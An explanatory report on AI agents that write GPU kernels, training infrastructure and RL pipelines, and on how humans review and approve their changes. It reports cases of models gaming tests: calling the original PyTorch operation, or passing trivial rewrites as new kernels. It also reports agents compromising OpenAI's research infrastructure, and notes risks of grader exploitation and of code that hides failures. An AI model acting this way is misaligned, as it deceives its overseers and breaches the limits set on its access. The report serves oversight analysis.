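# AI systems that write kernels, training infrastructure and reinforcement-learning pipelines under human approval

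## How AI training code works, and where a human approves a change

A training run produces an AI model by running several large programs together on hundreds or thousands of chips, often for weeks. Until recently, engineers at AI laboratories and infrastructure companies wrote nearly all of this software by hand. They now give much of the work to agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and act on the results over many steps. People still set the goals, review the proposed changes and approve them. Human approval here means a person's decision to merge a change (accept it into the shared codebase) or deploy it, whether or not that person has read all of it.

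The code falls into three layers. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU (the graphics processor that does most AI computation) or another AI chip. Training infrastructure is the software that spreads a run over many chips, feeds it data, saves its state and recovers from failures. A reinforcement-learning (RL) pipeline has a model attempt tasks, grades the attempts and updates the model from the grades. All three leave room for improvement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who test agents on this kind of work in *RSIBench-Infra*, cite an estimate that widely used programs for serving language models reach about 22 to 38% of their theoretical maximum throughput, so closing part of that gap would get more work from the same chips.

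### Kernels and the cost of moving data

A kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, computes, and writes its outputs back. Main memory is large but comparatively slow. According to *TileMaxSim* (2026), a paper on one such kernel, the main memory of NVIDIA's H100 delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, and each of the chip's 132 processors has at most 228 kilobytes of much faster memory beside its arithmetic units. The faster memory totals about 30 megabytes, so most data has to stay in main memory.

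Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, compares a chip's arithmetic units to a factory and its main memory to a warehouse. In one second, the A100, the H100's predecessor, can load roughly 400 billion four-byte numbers and perform roughly 20 trillion ordinary operations. A kernel has to do about fifty operations on every number it loads before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed, and about a hundred if it also writes a result back. Doubling a number takes one operation. He timed a kernel that repeated the doubling, and its running time did not noticeably rise until it did 64 multiplications per number.

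Engineers express this as a bound, which MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* gives in the form

attainable speed ≤ min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity),

where arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved. Below the crossover a kernel is memory-bound and faster arithmetic does not help it. Above the crossover it is compute-bound. Matrix multiplication has dedicated circuits, and with those the A100 reaches 312 trillion operations per second, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns into a crossover of 156 operations per byte. Generating text for a single request sits at about one operation per byte, because the chip reads every weight of the model to produce one token, and it uses 0.6% of the arithmetic capacity. A training pass over 128 sequences at once reuses each weight many times and exceeds 200 operations per byte. An RL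 pipeline contains both kinds of work, so it needs kernels tuned for both.

The balance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth also changes with the hardware. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed rose by a factor of about 3.3 and memory bandwidth by only 1.5, according to figures in *FlashFuser* (2025). A kernel that kept the older chip's arithmetic units busy may leave the newer chip's units waiting for data, which is one reason kernels always need more work.

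Kernel fusion is the standard way to reduce memory traffic. Suppose a program takes the cosine of every number in a list, then the cosine of each result. Two separate kernels would each read from main memory and write back to it, making four trips. A fused kernel makes two, because it does both operations while the number is on the chip. With half the traffic, a memory-bound job takes about half the time. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, took fusion close to its limit by merging a small language model's whole forward pass, from input to prediction, into one kernel. It ran more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems on an H100. Compilers handle simple fusions automatically, but a person, or now an AI agent, has to write the harder ones for a particular model on a particular chip.

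### One training step on many chips

In a training step, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), and the software measures the error as a single number called the loss. A backward pass then computes how each weight contributed to the loss, and a routine called the optimizer adjusts the weights. For a large model, this process does not fit on one chip.

In *Miles v0.1* (2026), the report on its open-source RL system, the infrastructure company RadixArk describes training GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters. Its engineers used 32 GPUs for training and 32 more to generate rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task by the model). The optimizer alone stores 12 bytes per parameter, or nearly nine terabytes in total. Split across the 32 training GPUs, that is about 279 gigabytes per GPU, more than each can hold, so the engineers kept the optimizer's data on disk and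 loaded it piece by piece during each update.

They split the rest of the job across 32 GPUs in three ways. The model's 78 layers were divided into four consecutive stages, each with four pairs of GPUs. The two GPUs in a pair shared each large weight matrix, and each pair processed a quarter of every training sequence. During a step, the GPUs exchange partial results forward through the stages and then backward, so one slow or failed GPU can hold up all the others.

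Much infrastructure code exists to prevent errors that would not cause a crash. *Miles v0.1* gives an example. If a run resumes from a saved checkpoint and the optimizer's records are missing, the software could restart them from zero without warning, and training would continue but go worse. RadixArk's code does not let the run resume in that case. If an agent removed that check to simplify the code, an ordinary speed test would not reveal the problem.

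### One reinforcement-learning cycle

In the RL cycle of the same GLM-5.2 run, the pipeline draws eight command-line coding tasks, and the model attempts each one eight times. Each attempt runs in its own sandbox, an isolated machine that the pipeline deletes afterwards, and is limited to 30 turns and one hour. A grader, here the task's own test script, scores the result.

The pipeline then compares each rollout with the others at the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives the group-relative advantage of rollout i as

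Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, for a reward of 1, and six fail, for 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. Rarer successes get larger advantages; a single success in eight would get about +2.65. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, points out that if all eight attempts get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Because the advantages depend only on the grades, an attempt that fools the test script is reinforced as much as one that solves the problem, so faults in the grader's code lead to faults in the model.

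After the update, the pipeline copies the new weights to the engine that generates rollouts, and the cycle starts again. For a 744-billion-parameter model on 16 training machines and 16 rollout machines, RadixArk cut the copy time from 58.3 seconds to 8.5 by letting training GPUs write weights directly into the memory of the rollout GPUs that needed them. On a single machine, though, the same method was up to 70% slower than the one it replaced.

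Pipelines also lose a lot of time to waiting. The trainer can't use a rollout until its whole group has grades, and in the simplest schedule it also waits for every group. *RolloutPipe* (2026) describes a case with 96 groups of eight in which the first group finished after 200 seconds and the last after 400, with the trainer idle in between. Many pipelines therefore let generation and training overlap, which means training on some rollouts from slightly outdated weights.

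The rollout engine and the trainer use different kernels and numerical precision, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. The gap is usually tiny, but many large models route each token to a few of many experts, and a rounding difference can change which experts are chosen. In RadixArk's example, the rollout engine picks experts 2 and 7 while the trainer picks 2 and 8, so the update changes an expert that had no part in producing the token. Pipelines can correct for the mismatch by capping the weight given to any one token, or by recording the original routing and replaying it. Someone approving a new kernel therefore can't rely on its own test alone, because a kernel that is correct to within rounding can still disturb an RL run.

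### From request to deployment

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the kernels for one operation in a training run. The change usually passes through six stages, though some teams separate them more strictly than others.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer describes the task | Set the goal, the limits and the measure of success |
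| Agent edits | The agent measures, rewrites and retries | Watch or interrupt; often nothing |
| Automated tests | Servers run the new code and time it | Choose the tests beforehand, check the measurements afterwards |
| Review | A person, another model or both examine the change | Read the code, check the measurements, or only press approve |
| Merge | The change enters the shared codebase | Give or withhold the final approval |
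| Staged deployment | A small job uses the new code first, then larger ones | Compare with the old version, stop, go back |

The initial request matters more than it may seem. With CompileIQ, an NVIDIA tool that searches for better compiler settings, the developer writes a function that scores each candidate. The sample configuration runs the search for 20 generations from a pool of 32 candidates. CompileIQ is a search program, not a language model, but the division of labour is similar. The search can worsen anything the score doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues address this problem by writing limits into the task. Their agents may fuse kernels, rearrange memory and change the order of additions, but they may not change the training objective or omit required computation, which would be the easiest way to make a program fast.

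The agent then works alone, for up to eight hours in that benchmark. For the serving tasks, it follows a written procedure. It times the existing code as a baseline for the new version, finds the bottleneck, traces it to particular code, and tests a fix in isolation and then in the whole system. It repeats the process as the bottleneck shifts.

Automated tests come next. Software teams usually package a proposed change as a pull request, which shows the altered lines beside the old ones. At RadixArk, every pull request triggers style checks, bans on certain known-bad patterns, and training tests on real GPUs. The test system also compares each run's metrics with those of earlier runs to catch a slow drift that no single run would show. Wu and colleagues separate the agent more strictly from the code that evaluates it. They apply the agent's files to a clean copy of the system, and a separate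 job that never loads those files does the timing. A submission must also pass a quality gate, a fixed test that its results have not degraded. For three of the four training tasks, the gate replays stored inputs and requires the loss to stay within 2% of the original, and the size of the weight gradients within 15%, at every update.

A passing result should somewhat reassure the person who sees it. The longest of those replays covers 64 updates, and Wu and colleagues note that their gates test local numerical behaviour, not whether a full run would end in an equally good model. *Miles v0.1* calls a model "supported" whether it was tested in a full-scale run, in a version with fewer layers, or only with unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, so a reviewer needs to know which kind of test was used.

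A reviewer who reads the code may notice a missing check, like the one for optimizer records, and one who checks the measurements can ask what the timing included and how many runs support it. RadixArk, for example, reports that the average reward in its GLM-5.2 run rose from 0.438 to 0.556 over 100 steps, but declines to call that an improvement because one run cannot separate it from chance. A reviewer can also approve a change just because its tests passed, and the merge record will look the same as if they had read the code or checked the measurements. Models now do some of the reviewing too. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a language model examines the agents' work for attempts to exploit the test. As agents propose more changes, people's time to read them becomes scarce.

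Staged deployment tries a change on a short run or a few machines before the main job, which gives engineers a last chance to catch what the tests missed. Undoing a faulty change is harder in training than in most software. Engineers can fix a faulty website update by restoring the old version. In training, the faulty code has already altered the model's weights, so they must also return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training done since.

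### What a faster part does for the whole

The agent in the example reports that its kernels run 1.5 times as fast as before. The person approving the change should care about a different number, the end-to-end speedup of the training job. Amdahl's law connects the two. If the affected code takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

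The first term in the denominator is the share of time that the change does not affect, and the second is the affected share after the speedup. If kernels take 30% of each step and become 1.5× faster, the new step takes 0.7 + 0.3/1.5 = 0.9 of the old time, for an overall speedup of 1.11×. Even if the kernels took no time, the step would still take 0.7 of its old time, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1.43×. Economic models of AI research use the same arithmetic, with coding as only one share of the work.

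Published results show that a kernel's speedup can differ greatly from the resulting speedup in training. NVIDIA's *Boosting MoE Training Throughput with Advanced Fusion Kernels* reports that new fused kernels run 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the unfused ones, but that training speeds up by only 8% for the model DeepSeek-V3. By Amdahl's law, this is consistent with the original kernels taking 15 to 32% of each training step. The same page reports a 93% training speedup for another model, GPT-OSS. Faster kernels alone would explain that only if the original kernels had taken more than nine-tenths of the step. NVIDIA says the new kernels also removed points where the GPU had to wait for the CPU, so the change affected much more than the operations it replaced. Either training speedup would mislead a reviewer who assumed it applied to a different model.

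The law also assumes that the parts run one after another. In an RL pipeline where generation and training overlap, the slower of the two determines the overall speed. *Miles v0.1* uses the number of finished groups waiting for the trainer to indicate which side is slower. When that number stays at zero, the trainer is waiting for rollouts, and a faster training kernel only makes it wait longer.

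## Company reports: kernels written by AI and used in production

Google, Meta, Anthropic and several infrastructure companies report that they now use kernels that AI systems wrote or improved. For whole jobs, the reported gains range from about 1% less time to train a large language model to up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU when serving one. Some single kernels became many times faster. Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, and companies choose which successes to publish, so the figures are better evidence of what the method can achieve than of how often it succeeds.

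### The loop that produces a kernel

*KernelAgent*, from the developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for writing AI models, describes tuning kernels by hand as a loop. Engineers profile the kernel (measure how it uses the chip), find the bottleneck, change the code and measure again. This typically takes days or weeks. AI systems automate the loop and can run it hundreds of times.

Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was the first well-documented system of this kind to speed up the training of a frontier model. It maintains a population of programs and improves them in rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes its two main parts: a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator that scores the results. For a kernel, one round usually goes like this:

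1. The system shows the model a reference program, some earlier attempts and their test results, and the model writes a new version.
2. The system compiles the new version. If compilation fails, the error message goes into a later prompt.
3. It runs the new version and the reference on the same inputs and rejects the new version if the outputs differ by more than a small tolerance.
4. It times the versions that pass and often profiles them, to find out whether memory or arithmetic limits their speed.
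5. It stores the best versions and starts again, until it reaches a target, uses up its budget or stops making progress.

The scores come from running the code. PyTorch's kernel agents also check their work with the compiler, a reference program and a GPU instead of using a model to judge it.

AlphaEvolve keeps the fastest program it has found, along with others that differ from it in length or complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. If it kept only the fastest program, every later attempt would descend from that one, and the search could get stuck on a design that can't be improved further.

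Meta built its own system, KernelEvolve, mainly for the models that select and rank advertisements. A blog post, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), summarizes it, and a longer paper, *KernelEvolve* (2025), gives the details. The system arranges its attempts as a tree, in which each new kernel branches off from an earlier one. It scores a kernel as

score = running time of compiled PyTorch / running time of the new kernel,

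and gives zero to a kernel that fails to run or produces wrong results. This is a fairly demanding baseline, because PyTorch's compiler already performs simple fusions.

In the paper's examples, the model makes its first ten attempts independently and the next forty with feedback from earlier ones. The feedback raised the best speedup from 2.8× to 3.05× for the cosine function and from 0.64× to 0.70× for addition, where the generated kernel remained slower than the compiler's. Division and finding a maximum stayed near 1.0×. Such basic operations leave little to improve, and Meta used them mainly to test whether the system could write correct code.

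Timing errors can mislead the search, because the version with the fastest measured time may not actually be the fastest. If 200 equally fast kernels have measured times that scatter with a standard deviation of 5%, the best will typically look about 14% faster than average. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the chip company MetaX and Fudan University. The team kept timing fluctuations within 1% by warming up the chip, repeating each measurement and discarding outliers.

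Both teams also use the records of past searches to train models. Du and colleagues select the individual edits that made a correct kernel much faster and train their model on them. Meta trains smaller models by reinforcement learning, with measured kernel performance as the reward. As in any RL pipeline, the model may learn to exploit a flaw in the test.

### What engineers specify

An AlphaEvolve user supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. A KernelEvolve user names the operation, the chip and the performance goal, and Meta's testing software handles most of the remaining work. In both cases, people must first decide what counts as a valid improvement.

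*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. A kernel's purpose is easier to state, since a computer can check its output and measure its running time, but engineers still have to forbid shortcuts. KernelEvolve's rules prohibit the model from presenting a wrapped library routine as a new kernel and from leaving tests incomplete. Kernel-Smith checks at run time that the generated code executes, because models sometimes called the original PyTorch operation instead and passed the test with a speedup of about 1×.

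Du and colleagues also found, by looking at the results themselves, that some strong models rewrote simple additions as new kernels. These kernels passed every check but had little engineering value, which a person who reads only the test report could miss.

Each file that KernelEvolve generates contains the new kernel, an ordinary PyTorch version for comparison and the code that creates the test inputs. Separate, fixed software then builds the timing scripts from that file. This protects the timing code from the model, but a slow comparison version or an easy set of inputs could still make a kernel look better than it is. If a model also writes the comparison version or the input code, a reviewer needs to check those as well as the kernel.

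### Gains in training

AlphaEvolve's best-known result in AI training concerns Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Google reports a 23% speedup for a matrix multiplication kernel and a 1% cut in Gemini's training time, but nobody outside the company can time a Gemini run. An article in AI Infra Summit (2026), written by the makers of a competing compiler, cites the gain of roughly 1% as an example of how kernel speedups produce smaller gains in a complete system.

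Amdahl's law relates the two figures. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 18.7%, of its running time. If that saving shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken 0.01/0.187 = 5.3% of training time. If "23%" means that the kernel took 23% less time, its share was 0.01/0.23 = 4.3%. AlphaEvolve therefore improved a part that took about 4 to 5% of the run, which is the most that any speedup of that kernel could have saved.

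Saving 1% of training time is still worthwhile at this scale, because a ten-week run would finish about 17 hours earlier. Later runs would also save 1% if they spent the same share of their time in that kernel. To save much more, Google would have to speed up many other parts of the run.

Google and others have since used AlphaEvolve for much more than this kernel. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code among its applications, and later papers apply it to mathematics and encryption. Du and colleagues built Kernel-Smith on OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve.

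Meta reports a much larger training gain, with over 25% more throughput for an advertising model on MTIA, the chip it designs for its own data centres. With 25% more throughput, the same training takes 20% less time, so by Amdahl's law the replaced code must have taken at least 20% of the original time, and about 26% if the new kernels were 4.6 times as fast on average.

Two differences from the Gemini case probably explain most of the gap. Meta replaced several kinds of kernels in the model, and the existing software probably had more room for improvement because few engineers outside Meta have written code for MTIA. Meta's result is also for a recommendation model, which relies on many unusual operations that standard libraries do not cover. The same system would not necessarily speed up the training of a large language model on NVIDIA chips by 25%.

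### Gains in serving

In Meta's largest reported whole-system gain, KernelEvolve raised the serving throughput of Andromeda, another Meta advertising model, by more than 60% on NVIDIA GPUs. About 38% fewer GPUs can then handle the same load. According to Meta, the earlier version already used PyTorch's compiler and NVIDIA's libraries, so the gain was over code that was already tuned.

Together AI, which rents out GPUs and serves open models, released Together Compiler in November 2026. The compiler's agents rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass. According to Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, the small model Llama 3.2 1B generated 2,118 tokens per second on NVIDIA's B200 GPU with the agents' kernels, 28% more than the 1,649 with hand-written megakernels.

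Fusion matters so much in serving because a GPU needs time to start and finish each kernel. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* gives the example of GLM-5, a large language model that reads about 21 gigabytes of weights per token when serving a single request. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, which would allow about 3,047 tokens per second. Actual speeds are far lower, mainly because of the delays around individual kernels. A megakernel, such as the Hazy Research one described earlier, removes most of these delays by running the whole forward pass as one program.

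The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much more speed Together's agents could have gained. Llama 3.2 1B has about 2.5 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each, and one B200 reads about 8 terabytes per second. If the test served one request at a time at that precision, the hardware limit would be about 3,200 tokens per second. The hand-written version would have reached about half that limit and the agents' version about two-thirds.

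Hand-written megakernels are a hard baseline to beat. Together AI reports that one its engineers wrote for a voice-agent company, also for Llama 3.2 1B, cut the wait for the first 64 tokens from 281 milliseconds to 77. A 28% improvement over such specialist work may be a greater achievement than a several-fold improvement over ordinary code. But the 28% result is for one very small model, and running time is distributed differently in larger ones.

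*GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026) reports Together AI's claim of up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X. The figure is a best case from the company's own tests, and no independent confirmation has been published.

Together AI wants to repeat the process continually. Its *Polymorphic Inference* describes agents that keep production systems tuned as models, traffic and chips change, and Cross reports a goal of delivering improvements within 24 hours of a new open model's release. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) presents a similar service-side system, in which agents generate specialized inference kernels and the system validates them.

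Faster serving could also speed up the rollouts in an RL pipeline, but none of these figures measures that effect.

### What the large multiples are measured against

*KernelEvolve* gives most prominence to a speedup of "up to 17 times", which was achieved on a single MTIA kernel, the backward pass of a normalization step. The paper gives speedups for eleven operations, with a median of 4.6× and a low of 1.25× for a retrieval operation. The median covers only a selection of workloads that Meta presents as successes.

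The paper describes the baseline for these figures as PyTorch, but that label covers more than one kind of comparison. The search compares its kernels with compiled PyTorch. For one-dimensional convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along a sequence, the paper compares them with two ordinary PyTorch calls. One is the direct call. The other reshapes the data so that PyTorch can use NVIDIA's better-tuned routine for two-dimensional convolution, a common trick among engineers. Some of the results on an H100 with 16-bit numbers were:

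| Layer (batch × input channels × output channels × length) | Speedup over direct call | Speedup over reshaped call |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 96 × 96 × 200 | 1.91× | 1.26× |
| 2,048 × 96 × 96 × 200 | 2.30× | 1.62× |
| 32 × 256 × 256 × 1,024 | 1.32× | 0.91× |
| 64 × 768 × 768 × 1,024 | 0.63× | 0.49× |

Much of the gain disappears against the better baseline. For the largest layer, the generated kernel takes about twice as long as the reshaped call. None of the 16-bit H100 results comes close to the 6.5× speedup for one-dimensional convolution in the paper's summary, so that figure must come from other conditions. An engineer who deploys such a kernel can keep the old routine for the sizes where the old routine is faster, if the tests covered those sizes.

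Kernel-Smith uses a weaker baseline for its search, PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operations one by one without compiling them. A kernel that only fuses two operations can run faster than eager mode but slower than the compiler's output. Speedups from Kernel-Smith, KernelEvolve and Together Compiler are therefore not comparable, even for similar operations.

A speedup over PyTorch does not show how a kernel compares with one written by a human expert. On that comparison, Meta's blog post says that KernelEvolve often matches or exceeds expert performance, while the KernelEvolve paper describes the system's MTIA kernels as approaching hand-optimized performance.

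### Kernels for unfamiliar chips

For some kernels, Meta cares more about having a working version than a fast one. Its advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare data, and if one of them has no kernel for MTIA, Meta may have to run that step on separate CPU servers. In one production model, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 61 milliseconds without separate servers and at least 97 milliseconds with them. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one type of chip, and it now needs thousands of combinations of kernel and chip.

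Language models' training data contains little about MTIA because its documentation is not public. Without help, the models write ordinary GPU code, which fails to compile or gives wrong results. KernelEvolve therefore keeps a knowledge base of more than 100 documents, with 15 to 40 for each type of chip, and selects from them according to the latest test results. If compilation fails because the model used an unknown MTIA instruction, the system adds the relevant language manual to the next prompt. If memory bandwidth limits a kernel, it adds documents on the chip's memory. The model does not need retraining. KernelEvolve also adds successful techniques to the knowledge base for later searches.

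The manuals can also introduce choices that affect accuracy. MTIA, for example, has circuits that look up approximate values of common functions instead of calculating them. This is faster but may be less accurate. The people who set the test's tolerance in effect decide whether a kernel may use these circuits.

Meta tested correctness by having the system generate kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI350 and MTIA. All 480 combinations passed. The blog post describes the accuracy check as bitwise, but the paper says the outputs had to agree within a tolerance that depends on the number format. The paper's description is more plausible, since a kernel that adds numbers in a different order often rounds differently. The test shows the system can produce usable code for a chip missing from its training data. However, it covers simple operations on selected inputs,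 and even a small rounding difference can matter in an RL run.

In a November 2026 video, shortly before its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD GPUs in three days with almost no human intervention. It said the model had ported or written nearly all the kernels, and estimated that the work would otherwise have taken six to twelve months.

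Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* compares the different versions of this claim. A footnote on the investor slide limits the three days to prompt processing, the step in which a model reads its input before it starts to answer. The three-day figure covers getting one model to "a useful level of performance" on the MI355X. In its prospectus, Anthropic credits its engineering teams, working with Claude, and says only that they bring chips into production more quickly. The estimate of six to twelve months comes from experience with earlier chips, not from a second team doing the same job by hand. Anthropic has not said how fast the model runs on AMD's chips compared with NVIDIA's.

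The narrower claim, about how soon a chip becomes usable, would still mean a large change in engineering time if true. Having a usable chip sooner can help a laboratory short of computing capacity, even if the first kernels are slow.

Agents also need access to the new chips to test their code. The research firm SemiAnalysis found a constant shortage of GPUs for this purpose inside AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. Meta had a similar problem on a smaller scale, because one machine can run hundreds of agents but holds only eight GPUs or 24 MTIA chips. An agent with its own chip would occupy it for 8 to 12 minutes, and the chip would be idle for most of that time while the model wrote code. Meta now sends finished candidate kernels to a shared pool of hundreds of chips.

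### Who approves deployment

The companies describe their searches in much more detail than their decisions to deploy. In Meta's blog post, an engineer sets the goal, the system searches on its own, and the result is a validated kernel "ready for production deployment". The post does not mention anyone reviewing the kernel before deployment, though Meta may well require this, as large companies usually do for shared code.

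Cross reports second-hand that engineers must approve every Together Compiler change before it reaches production, however well it performed in tests. Cross adds that Together AI has not published how the review works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers read the code or only the test results.

In Kernel-Smith, Du and colleagues report accepted pull requests to SGLang and LMDeploy, two widely used programs for serving language models. Both are open source, so anyone can read the accepted code and the discussion around it. Acceptance means that a maintainer was willing to include the kernel. It does not show how much faster the whole program became, or how many generated kernels Du and colleagues discarded before finding ones worth submitting.

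Review could also become a bottleneck. Meta built KernelEvolve because its experts could not tune thousands of combinations by hand, and those same experts are best able to judge the generated code.

### Which results become public

To estimate the typical gain from AI-written kernels, a reader would need to know how many searches a company ran, how many kernels it deployed, their median effect on the whole job and how many it later withdrew. Meta's blog post gives whole-model gains for two models, although its paper says KernelEvolve writes kernels for hundreds. The other models may have gained just as much, or Meta may have picked the two best.

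Several of the companies also have a financial interest in the results they report. Together AI sells the service that its compiler speeds up, and Anthropic made its claim to prospective shareholders. AMD benefits if customers believe that AI can translate software written for NVIDIA's chips. These interests give the companies a reason to publish striking results early and omit disappointing ones, though they do not make the published numbers false.

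Meta's own convolution measurements include cases where the new kernel was slower. In August 2025, AMD researchers tested an agent called GEAK on 30 kernels that experts had written. According to Tom's Hardware, GEAK got 19 right, and those 19 ran on average at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions. By July 2026, an AMD executive was saying that some AI-generated kernels beat the most carefully hand-tuned versions. That suggests rapid progress, but the GEAK results included failures, and the executive did not say how many kernels fell short.

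## Company reports: training infrastructure and reinforcement-learning pipelines

An agent that rewrites a kernel can compare the new kernel's output with that of a reference program. There is no such reference for much of the other work on a training run, like finding out why a job crashed, why a model's scores stopped rising or whether a grader scores fairly. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer MiniMax all report that agents now do a large part of this work. They say that people chose the tasks, but they say much less about who checked and accepted the results. This omission matters most in RL pipelines, where a faulty change can alter what a model learns without causing a crash.

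### Anthropic: crashing jobs and 800 fixes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting (a value that a program reads from its machine) at a time. It traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

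Counting eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 times as fast, although the longer time is an estimate. The problem also suited an agent because the search mainly required patience and each test had a clear result, since a job either crashed or kept running. The engineer could check the fix just as easily by switching the flag on and off, so accepting it required little trust in Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic gives the incident as an example of its most open-ended category of task. It reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of such sessions in May 2026, as judged by another Claude model. The company does not describe any of the remaining sessions, roughly a quarter, in which Claude did not clearly succeed without corrections.

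In the second case, in April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut a class of API (the interface through which one program sends requests to another) errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a person would have needed four years, or a little over one working day per fix. Anthropic lists this among work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes made its system more reliable but did not save four years of anyone's time.

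April 2026 had 22 working days, so one person approving all 800 fixes that month would have had to get through about 36 a day, with 13 minutes for each if they did nothing else. Anthropic does not say whether the engineer read them all, read a sample, or relied on tests and the automated Claude reviewer that now examines proposed changes at the company. Sampling would be reasonable if most of the fixes were small and alike. The fall in errors is good evidence that the fixes worked, but code can also lower an error count by hiding failures, for example by returning an empty answer where it used to report a problem. Nothing suggests that Claude did this, but a reviewer would need to look beyond the error count to rule it out.

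### OpenAI: models that helped with their own training

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", but describes a more modest role than that phrase suggests. Staff used early versions to debug later versions' training, manage their deployment and interpret their test results.

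The research team had Codex monitor the training run, track patterns throughout it, analyse the quality of the model's interactions and propose fixes. Codex also built applications that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of its predecessors. Engineers used Codex on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and assembles the text it reads. Codex found bugs in how the harness assembled that text and traced the cause of low cache hit rates. The cache stores a serving system's work on text it has already processed, and the GPUs must repeat that work when a request misses the cache. A low hit rate is easy to overlook because the answers are still correct.

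During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex also adjusted the size of GPU clusters as traffic rose and fell. A person can hardly approve every adjustment in advance, so approval probably means setting limits on what the model may do, though OpenAI does not describe any. Scaling mistakes are fairly easy to undo, since an engineer can add missing GPUs back.

The account contains almost no measurements of the engineering work. OpenAI does not report how many faults Codex found in the training run, how many of its proposed fixes engineers accepted, or how much longer the run would have taken without it. "Codex" also refers to both a product and a family of models, so in several examples it is unclear whether an early GPT-5.3-Codex or an older model did the work.

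In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the questions.

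This evidence is more persuasive than a survey because it records what researchers did when they needed help, but it does not show that the agents' answers were right. A researcher whose job starts running again has little reason to check whether the fix also affected learning.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, technical help and run monitoring notably so, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure covers researchers' tasks of all kinds. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

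On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers, the isolated environments (or sandboxes) in which programs run. It restored the service with many more restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Sandboxes in a reinforcement-learning pipeline are both training equipment and a security barrier, so a change that makes them start faster or share more data may pass every training test and still need a security review.

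### MiniMax: an agent in the RL team

The most detailed description of a daily routine comes from MiniMax (2026), in a March post on its model M2.7. The company had an internal version of the model build a research harness, which connects to data pipelines, training environments and other infrastructure and keeps a memory between sessions. An RL experiment then goes roughly as follows:

| Stage | What M2.7 does | What the researcher does |
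|---|---|---|
| Idea | Helps review the literature | Proposes and discusses the idea |
| Preparation | Follows a preset specification, moves data into place | Sets the direction |
| Launch | Starts the experiment | Joins in for critical decisions |
| Training | Monitors progress, reads logs, analyses metrics, debugs | Joins in for critical decisions |
| Code changes | Writes fixes, opens merge requests, runs smoke tests | Joins in for critical decisions |

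MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30 to 50% of this workflow, but doesn't specify whether that means steps, tasks or working hours. If it means hours, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to between 1.43× and 2×, even if the agent's part took no time. The gain in calendar time would be smaller, because the experiments take as long as before.

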